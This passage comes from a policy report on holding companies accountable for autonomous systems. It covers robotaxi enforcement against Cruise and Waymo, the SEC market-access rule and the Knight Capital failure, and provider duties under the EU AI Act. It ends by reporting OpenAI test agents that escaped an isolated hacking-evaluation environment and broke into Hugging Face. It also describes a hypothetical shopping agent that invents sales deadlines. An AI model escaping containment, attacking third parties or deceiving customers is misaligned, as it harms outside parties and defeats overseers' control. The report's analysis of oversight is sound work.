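The total, about $2.1 million, was trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension was far more serious. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver in California, and by the end of 2024 General Motors had decided to stop funding Cruise's taxi service. Cost and competition also contributed to that decision.

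The DMV could punish Cruise only because it found out. Under the 2026 regulations, companies must send the DMV the full crash reports they send to federal regulators. The DMV can suspend a permit over misleading information in any submission, and can do so immediately if the company has misrepresented the safety of its driving system. The threat of suspension gives companies a strong reason to be honest only if they think they might be caught.

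### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's failures to stop for school buses were a test of corrective action. American drivers must normally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. Fortune (2025) reported that by early December 2025, Texas officials had documented at least 19 incidents that school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped buses, sometimes while students were getting on or off.

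Waymo changed its software during the autumn, but the Austin school district counted five violations in November after the company had told it about updates. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, and Waymo declined.

In December Waymo filed a voluntary recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A company can usually carry out a software recall wirelessly, and Waymo had finished updating the vehicles on 17 November, before it filed. The district still recorded more violations afterwards. The count had passed 20 by January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents, opened an inquiry.

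The recall therefore did not fully solve the problem, although the number of violations alone is not enough to tell whether the update helped. A fall from one illegal pass in every 100 encounters with a stopped bus to one in 1,000 would be a large improvement, but some violations would still occur. To measure any improvement, the regulator would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the update, and Waymo is best placed to count them.

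### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 taxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day, a Waymo taxi tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

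The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California from 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and found that the cars had kept entering closed lanes despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Nobody had been hurt in these incidents. The DMV acted on a pattern of dangerous conduct without waiting for a crash, and it let Waymo keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

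Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway trips in other states too. By 30 November it had issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One dealt with cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing. The other dealt with closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways, which is crude but more reliable than a software update that might not work.

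The DMV's regulations may discourage companies from issuing recalls readily. An open federal recall of a car's driving system is enough for the DMV to immediately suspend the permit for the affected cars. The DMV doesn't have to use that power, and probably wouldn't against a company that had already withdrawn the dangerous feature. But a cautious lawyer might advise a company to finish the repair before calling it a recall.

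### One correction or thousands of tickets

The main argument for correcting the fleet is that every car with the same software is likely to have the same fault. A ticket might teach one human driver not to make illegal U-turns, but it doesn't teach other drivers. If Waymo corrects the software, thousands of cars can improve quickly, including those no police officer saw.

Parking tickets suggest that small fines alone don't bring about such corrections. A parking ticket does not depend on finding a driver, so San Francisco could fine Waymo all along. The city issued the company 8,309 parking tickets, worth $957,008, between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The rate rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to about 21 a day in 2026. A growing fleet may explain much of the rise, but the fines did not stop the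 illegal parking.

The average ticket cost about $115. By September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California, so the San Francisco fines came to roughly five cents a trip. A company could easily treat fines that small as a routine cost of stopping where it is convenient.

The Carscoops headline *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) attributes 77% of the tickets to a single habit, so one correction might have prevented most of them. A regulator that could order Waymo to change that habit would achieve more than an officer who kept writing tickets.

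There is still a case for penalising single breaches. Some violations, such as illegally passing a school bus, are faults that the company wants to fix, but others may result from how it chooses to make the cars drive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described once-timid taxis that had become more assertive and were "bending traffic laws". If an illegal manoeuvre gets passengers home sooner and carries no fine, the company has a commercial reason to leave it in the software until the DMV objects. Even a small fine for each breach would add up across a large fleet.

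A driver who disputes a ticket can also go before a court, which independently rules on whether the violation happened. A notice of noncompliance may stay in a DMV file without anyone deciding whether the officer was right. Many human drivers will reasonably resent being fined for an illegal turn when a taxi company can make the same turn without a fine.

A better system would use notices to find faults and require corrections, and add a fine for breaches that recur after the company has reported the fault fixed. The first illegal pass of a school bus would lead to an investigation and a deadline for repair. Any pass after the deadline would bring a fine, perhaps in proportion to the size of the company's fleet. The regulator would have to set the deadline, since otherwise the company could avoid fines by never declaring the repair finished.

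## Automated trading: the broker that answers for every order

In the American stock market, a broker must check each order before it reaches an exchange. The broker is the accountable entity for the order even if a customer's software sent it and nobody at the broker has seen the code. Checking orders in advance lets the broker prevent some breaches, whereas a regulator can usually correct a taxi fleet only after a car has broken a rule.

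The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, created this duty in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC had ordinary trading programs in mind, but those programs, like today's AI agents, act on their own and very fast.

### How an order reaches an exchange

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so everyone else trades through a member. A hedge fund that writes a program to trade shares, for example, opens an account with a member broker. Each of the program's orders then carries the broker's market participant identifier, a code showing the exchange which member is responsible for the order.

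Every order carries this code, which designates the party accountable for it. When the SEC consulted on the rule, the New York Stock Exchange explained that an exchange must be able to hold a specific party responsible for each order, and that first investigating who was behind it would be impractical.

Brokers were already legally responsible for all trading under their identifiers before 2010, but some did not know what that trading was. Under an arrangement called sponsored access, a customer's orders went to the exchange without passing through the broker's computers. In the riskiest version, "naked" access, nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. Customers gained speed, lower costs and secrecy for their strategies. Some brokers relied only on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls.

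The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A broker that had given a customer naked access would be responsible for all of these orders but unable to stop any of them. Unlike the generic drug makers in *PLIVA*, who were denied control by law, these brokers had chosen to give it up.

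### What the broker must check

Rule 15c3-5 ended naked access by requiring automatic checks before an order goes to the exchange. The broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its system must reject any order that would exceed them. If the Chicago fund has a limit of $1 million and trades on five exchanges, the broker could allow it $200,000 on each. Orders count towards the limit when the customer enters them, because waiting until they have gone through may be too late.

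The system must also be reasonably designed to reject obvious mistakes, such as an order to buy 2 shares at $2,000 when the buyer meant 2,000 shares at $2. It must look for duplicate orders, block orders for shares the customer may not trade, and let only authorised people use the trading system.

Some breaches don't show up in a single order. In a wash sale, a trader secretly buys from itself to create a false impression of activity, and the buy and sell orders each look normal on their own. The rule therefore requires that the broker's surveillance staff immediately receive a report of every completed trade, but it allows them to look for manipulation afterwards.

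The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can buy checking software from a company independent of the customer, but only the broker's own staff may adjust the settings. Otherwise, the SEC reasoned, the customer would in effect be policing itself. The one exception is that a broker may assign certain legal checks, by written contract, to another registered broker that knows the final customer better. The broker with access to the exchange remains responsible for whether those checks work.

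Several firms told the SEC that exchanges should check orders because they could treat them all alike. The SEC let exchanges add their own checks but kept brokers responsible for checking. That was probably right, because an exchange sees only the orders that reach it, while a broker can see a customer's orders across exchanges and knows roughly how much money the customer has.

The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The chief executive is therefore a nominated individual, much like an airline's accountable executive.

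Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker's controls to be "reasonably designed", not perfect. A bad order that gets past good checks does not in itself violate the rule, though it may break another one. But a broker with poor checks is in violation even when nothing goes wrong. Britain's self-driving law takes almost the opposite approach, because responsibility depends on the infraction itself.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

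Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its software split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this software lost the company more than $460 million in a morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault began with Power Peg, a feature that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

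In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation.

At about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending staff automatic e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't act on them.

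When trading began, customer orders reached the eighth server and switched Power Peg on. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, gave no automatic warning and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

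Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have.

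Nobody at Knight had decided to sell those shares. American rules forbid a broker to sell shares it doesn't own unless it has borrowed them or has good reason to think it can, and Knight's software sold them without meeting either condition. The SEC still attributed the breach to Knight. It even called the violations wilful, although Knight arguably didn't know what its software was doing that morning. In securities law, a wilful violation requires only that a company knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

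Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost. It also had to hire an independent consultant, adopt the consultant's recommendations or agreed alternatives, and have the consultant check the results. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

### Which control would have stopped it

| Missing control | What it could have done |
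|---|---|
| A second technician's check | Found the missed server before 1 August |
| Alerts based on the 97 e-mails | Given staff up to 89 minutes' warning |
| A comparison of orders entering and leaving the software | Detected that 212 orders had become millions |
| A capital limit that blocks new orders | Stopped the trading once the position was too large |
| A procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | Let staff stop the orders before they had found the cause |

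A second technician would have been the cheapest way to prevent this accident, but might not have prevented the next one. The capital limit is the most useful of the five because it works even if nobody understands the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading within seconds. Knight might have needed a higher limit in practice because the account also held other positions, but even a $250 million limit would have stopped the software in under two minutes.

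Rule 15c3-5 already required a capital limit of this kind. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule, but in their review they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the live market by mistake. Knight fixed that problem but did not look for similar ones elsewhere.

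The chief executive's certificate did not help either. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive and eight senior employees who signed supporting statements all believed Knight was compliant. Having to sign may make a chief executive ask more questions, but it adds little if the employees who answer them are all mistaken.

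### Controlling the gate

Every order must pass through the broker, so the broker can refuse an order before any harm occurs and cut off a program that keeps misbehaving. By contrast, a drug company cannot stop a doctor from writing a dangerous prescription, and the holder of an aircraft's type certificate cannot stop a flight. Both learn of problems from reports and then try to correct them.

The broker doesn't need to have built the program, either. Knight wrote its own faulty software, but a position limit would work equally well on a customer's program that nobody at the broker could inspect. Developers of AI agents often cannot predict exactly what their agents will do, but a gatekeeper only has to decide which actions to allow.

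The gate also helps if the accountable entity disappears. Unlike an aircraft or a self-driving car, a trading program cannot keep operating, because it cannot send orders to an exchange until another broker accepts it.

Brokers also have a strong financial reason to check orders, because they bear the immediate risk that a customer can't pay. Knight lost far more from the trades than from the penalty. The retailer in the shopping example lacks this incentive, since an agent that invents deadlines may well increase its sales.

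### AI agents with brokerage accounts

American brokers have begun to let customers' AI agents trade. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), a broker popular with small investors, announced that customers could connect an agent of their choice to a separate account and let it buy and sell shares. The agent can spend only the money in that account, and the customer can disconnect it at any time. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI agents to outside services (LexBlog, *Agents at the Gate*, 2026).

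Robinhood says that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers assume all the risk. This disclaimer may affect whether the broker or the customer bears a loss, but it should not affect how Rule 15c3-5 applies, because the rule covers orders however the customer produces them. Whichever broker sends the agent's order to the exchange must still check it.

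Those checks protect the market much better than they protect the customer. If an agent misreads a news story and puts a customer's entire $8,000 into one failing company, the order will pass because it is small, correctly priced and within the credit limit.

Foster and Sherman (2026), writing with other House Democrats, asked the SEC in June whether any of a broker's duties change when a customer chooses to use an outside agent, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also worried that many agents trained on similar data might all sell at once, which no limit on a single customer would prevent. They requested answers by 31 July. Two weeks later, the SEC had not replied publicly, according to the personal blog elmerdata.ai.

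SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in May that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). This clearly covers a broker's own agent, but it is less clear that a broker "deploys" an agent that a customer brings.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, has given more practical advice. In December 2025 it warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority users meant to give them, and make decisions that are hard to trace. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* added that agents may lack the "transparency and predictability" that normal supervision assumes. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported that some brokers were already exploring agents that devise and carry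 out trading strategies.

According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, suggested that firms keep agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, log what the agents do, and make clear who can shut them down. These suggestions are not new rules, and they seem to be aimed at brokers' own agents. The advice to keep agents out of trading systems is awkward in a market where a customer's agent can already place trades.

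Other American regulators have not settled the matter. Some participants at a Treasury-led meeting in March asked for updated expectations about human review of AI agents, according to the council of federal financial regulators (FSOC, 2026). In May, Michael Selig, who chairs the futures regulator, said the agency might write rules on how exchanges and other regulated firms use AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*).

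### Agents without a gate, and gatekeepers that refuse

Most software agents do not act through a single gate. An office agent might send e-mails, edit files, book travel and run code on a rented server. The e-mail provider sees only the e-mails and the travel site sees only the booking, so neither could recognise a breach that depended on both. A gate also works only for conduct that a computer can check quickly. A payment company could block the shopping agent from spending £900 when the customer's limit was £100, but it would not know that the agent had lied about when the sale ended.

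Even in finance, not every trade passes through a broker's checks. Atkins pointed out that one piece of software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, can carry out a trade, manage the collateral and settle the transaction within seconds. Separate regulated firms traditionally do those jobs, and the SEC is considering how its definitions of a broker and an exchange should apply. In futures markets, Selig has asked staff to write rules for exchanges that let small investors trade without a broker, according to the law firm Willkie's *CFTC Chair's Speech Hints at Innovation-Friendly Policies* (2026). Without a broker, a regulator would have to assign the checks to the exchange or the clearing house, which settles the trades.

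A gatekeeper that answers for every action may also refuse customers. The SEC expects brokers to set credit limits after looking into a customer's finances and trading patterns, and a new AI agent has no trading history. A broker might earn a few dollars a month from the agent's owner but face a penalty in the millions if its controls prove inadequate, so refusing the owner could make commercial sense. British banks, for instance, have blocked AI agents. One refusal does little harm if the customer can go elsewhere, but if every gatekeeper makes the same calculation, private companies will have banned a kind of agent without any regulator deciding to do so.

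## The EU AI Act: the provider and how the role passes along the chain

Most AI agents have no gatekeeper like a broker. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, instead gives most duties to the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The role can pass to another company without a regulator's approval and without either company realising it.

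### Provider and deployer

A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. This definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, covers a retailer that commissions an agent and sells it under its own brand without writing any code. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this definition excludes "personal non-professional activity".

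In the shopping example, the agent builder is the provider of the agent, the retailer is the deployer, and the customer has no duties. The model maker provides a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Act has separate rules for those models.

The Act emphasizes the provider because lawmakers based its pre-release checks on EU product safety law. The duties go to the company that can correct every copy of the system, as with California's notices to the makers of driving systems.

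Most of the provider's duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that decides which customers may pay in instalments is probably high-risk, because the list includes judging a person's creditworthiness, but one that recommends coats is not.

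The Act has no direct equivalent of a marketing authorisation for such an agent. The provider does its own assessment of the agent. It then registers itself and the agent in an EU database, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). The database is a much weaker safeguard than the British register of self-driving cars, because no official first checks the company's competence or finances. A company that wrongly believes it is only a deployer won't be in the database.

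### What a provider must do after release

Suppose that in 2028 an agent builder in Boston sells a shopping agent that also decides who may pay in instalments, and a retailer in Lyon uses it. Under Article 72, the agent builder must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its life. The Commission was going to require a standard template for these plans, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027.

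On Monday 6 March, an analyst in Lyon notices that the agent has been refusing credit to people with North African surnames. This counts as a serious incident because the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The definition also includes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

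The agent builder must report the incident to the French authorities as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that the agent caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a final deadline of 15 days, which here is 21 March. The deadline is 10 days if someone dies, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement". That term roughly means a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, people in several member states. If shops in Spain and Italy used the same agent with the same bias, the agent builder might have only until 8 March.

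The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. It is unclear whether the deployer's awareness starts the 15 days for the provider. If the retailer waits ten days before telling the agent builder, the agent builder may have five days left, or it may have the full 15 if those words cover only a deployer that files the report itself. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025, and published a draft that September, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

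The agent builder must then investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before it alters the agent in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The rule is sensible for software because a hurried update could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

Under the general duty to correct in *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. If the instalment agent also invents a sales deadline, it breaks consumer law, but Article 20 applies only if this shows that it fails one of the AI Act's own requirements, such as accuracy. Britain's self-driving law has a simpler test, which is whether a human driver would have committed an offence.

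### The representative in the EU

Because the agent builder is in Boston, it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before selling the agent there. According to *Recital 82*, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the purpose is to ensure that someone established in the EU can always give the authorities the information they need about a system.

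A provider that fails to appoint a representative faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and authorities can restrict or ban its system (Friedl, 2025). The representative can be fined too, which gives it a reason to ask questions before accepting the job. But it is still a contact for the provider and has no power to repair the agent.

The representative must also end its mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. It has to tell the authorities why, which gives them an early warning. But ending the mandate leaves them without a contact in the EU when they are likely to need one. Medicines law avoids this because the marketing authorisation holder must itself be established in the EU.

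### What the deployer and the authorities can do

The retailer in Lyon has duties of its own under *Article 26*. It must follow the agent builder's instructions, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, monitor how the agent works, and assign competent people to oversee it. If the retailer has reason to think the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the agent builder and the authorities, and stop using the agent. After a serious incident, it must contact the agent builder immediately, and then the authorities.

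If the retailer cannot reach the agent builder, it must file the incident report itself. The authorities will therefore still hear about the incident if the accountable entity disappears, but nobody inherits the duty to repair the agent.

Under Article 79, the national authority can investigate an AI system that presents a risk and, if the system breaks the Act, order corrective action, withdrawal or recall. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and must inform the Commission and the other member states. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand measures when a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Aviation regulators have a similar power over aircraft that meet every design requirement.

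Which authority supervises the shopping agent depends on whether its builder also made the model. If one company had made both, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would normally supervise both. Here the agent builder is a separate company, so the French authorities supervise the agent and the AI Office supervises only the model. If the bias comes from the model, the two regulators will have to work out together which company to approach.

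For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can accept a company's promises to improve and make them legally binding. If the company breaks a promise, the AI Office can reopen the case and impose a fine. The Commission closed the Roche case after Roche promised to keep improving, but that promise was less enforceable.

### How the provider role moves

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a deployer, distributor or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system:

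- It puts its own name or trademark on the system. The Lyon retailer would become the provider if it renamed the instalment agent after itself, though the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies the system, broadly by making a change that the original provider did not plan for and that affects whether the system complies. Letting the agent use customers' social media posts in credit decisions could qualify.
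- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer had bought an ordinary shopping agent and added the instruction "decide who may pay in instalments", that one sentence could make it the provider.

The agent builder is then no longer the provider of that system, although it keeps the role for its other customers. The retailer must produce the technical documentation, monitor the agent and report incidents. A shop with no engineers could become the provider by accident under the AI Act, whereas EU aviation law lets a company take over a type certificate only after it shows that it can carry out the duties that come with it.

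The July amendments are meant to help the new provider. The original provider must give it enough documentation to assess whether the system complies, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide technical access for testing. An original provider that refuses can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

However, the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Most agent builders' lawyers will probably want this prohibition in the contract. The retailer would then have all the duties of a provider without the information it needs to carry them out. Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with its suppliers about information and access, but an agent builder that has forbidden high-risk use has little reason to sign.

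### An agent that does whatever it is asked

The provider is harder to identify if the agent has no fixed job. Suppose a software company sells an office agent, and a manager at a haulage firm asks it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is one of the eight high-risk areas. If the software company sold the agent for any task, the agent was arguably high-risk from the start and the software company is the provider. If the software company ruled out recruitment, the haulage firm has arguably changed the agent's purpose and become the provider.

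The answer depends heavily on how the software company describes the agent's purpose. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say it is unsettled whether authorities may consider how people actually use the agent, rather than only that description.

In draft guidelines in May 2026, the Commission proposed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials suggested that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertised an agent that "handles your hiring" could not avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding recruitment in the small print. The guidelines were still in draft in July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

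This rule works well against dishonest disclaimers, but an agent can also choose a high-risk task by itself. The manager might have asked it only to "sort out the driver vacancy", and the agent might have decided to rank the applicants. Article 25 applies when a company or person changes a system's purpose, and the agent is neither. If the software company had honestly excluded recruitment everywhere, it could say it never intended this use, and the haulage firm could say it never asked for it.

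Model updates raise a similar problem. If the model maker releases a new version and the instalment agent starts judging applicants differently, someone may have substantially modified a high-risk system. That could be the model maker, which changed the model, or the agent builder, which let its agent switch to the new version. The agent builder seems the better candidate because it put the agent on the market and could have tested the new version first, but the Act's text doesn't settle this.

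### What applies in December 2026

The EU has postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their authorities in time.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | In force since February 2025, with new bans on AI-made sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images since 2 December 2026 |
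| General-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Orders to correct, withdraw or recall (Article 79) | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but only for high-risk systems |
| Corrective action, representatives for high-risk systems, deployers' duties and changes of provider (Articles 20, 22, 26 and 25) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

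The EU did not postpone the chapter that contains the rules on monitoring and incident reports, but those rules cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems do not apply yet. The most natural reading is that nobody has to file an incident report before December 2027.

Authorities can already use their Article 79 powers, though against fewer systems. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial online copy of the Act, the procedure covers banned systems and systems that break the transparency rules, as well as high-risk systems.

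So if the shopping agent invented a deadline for a customer in Lyon this month, the Act would be of little use. The agent builder must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, but it may well have done so. The Act bans deceptive techniques only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, and a hurried purchase of a £90 coat is unlikely to meet that test. The authorities could pursue the retailer under ordinary consumer law, but the AI Act would not make the agent builder rewrite its instruction about closing sales quickly.

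Some systems will escape the postponed rules even after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later copies of the same model. Developers update AI agents so often that the exemption may not last long, but companies have a reason to describe each update as minor in order to keep it.

### Does the Act lose sight of agents after release?

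Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits conventional AI much better than it suits agents. It assumes that a regulator can tell where a system begins and ends when it goes on sale, that the system's risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. They call this "artifact-centric" regulation because it treats an AI system as a finished object.

They illustrate the problem with a vending machine. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A test in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to how the system behaved at the Journal.

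Even a provider that tests carefully cannot foresee every combination of tools, instructions and customers an agent will encounter. The deployer sees those conditions but usually knows much less about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that accuracy, one of the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, is a useful measure for an agent that must weigh competing aims. If an agent allocates scarce housing assistance, for instance, there may be no single correct decision to measure it against.

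Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds a related weakness in the rules for halting AI systems. The Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but Perez says it does not specify in enough detail who may use it, when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. This criticism is slightly overstated, because Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend a dangerous system. But a retailer that suspends its own copy does not stop the copies in other shops.

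Perez also used two language models to classify reported incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases retained. When someone could in principle have stopped an agent but didn't, something technical was usually missing. If that is right, giving one company a legal duty to stop an agent will not be enough unless the company also builds a reliable way to do it.

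The best reply to these critics is that the Act still applies after a system is sold. A provider must monitor a high-risk system throughout its life, a deployer must report what it sees, and an authority can have the system withdrawn years after release. The amended Article 25 also requires companies to share some of the knowledge that Gardhouse and colleagues say is divided between them.

The Commission says the Act already covers agents. In a published answer that Gardhouse and colleagues quote, it says an agent will contain at least a general-purpose model and will usually count as an AI system because it has some form of interface. Model makers that follow the voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models also test them as parts of agents that use tools, keep monitoring them after release, and restrict them if the risks become unacceptable. But the code addresses dangers on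 the scale of biological weapons and major cyberattacks, and a false sales deadline falls far below that scale.

The critics are therefore right about the Act's coverage, but they understate what it can do once an agent is classed as high-risk. Monitoring, reporting and recall could work reasonably well for the instalment agent. These duties don't apply to the ordinary shopping agent, however many small breaches it commits, because they depend on an agent's intended use and not on its conduct. The July amendments did not change this, and they mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the organisations that test high-risk systems.

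### Finding a company to sue

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, deals with compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive is meant to ensure that an injured person can find a liable company in the EU. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the claimant can sue a company that stores, packs or ships the product. A distributor can become liable if it fails to identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked, and so can some online marketplaces. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's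 control is liable as its manufacturer, much as it might become the provider under the AI Act.

This works better for a physical product than for an AI agent that a shop reaches over the internet, which has no warehouse and may have no importer. The agent builder's representative under the AI Act could be the easiest company to sue, which may make the job expensive to insure.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover a customer who only overpaid for a coat. A company that pays compensation under the directive does not have to change its agent.

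## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and Britain's cyber bill

Most duties under the EU AI Act begin only when a company puts a system on the market or into use. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew that OpenAI was accountable for it. Accountability should have been easy to assign, because OpenAI had built the models, set their task and decided what they could do, and there was no separate agent builder or retailer to share the blame.

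### Who knew, and when

OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills with a set of problems called ExploitGym, some of which may be impossible to solve. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. About 700 agents took part, and they gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

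Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly. This sequence comes from OpenAI's own investigation, which Forlini (2026) summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

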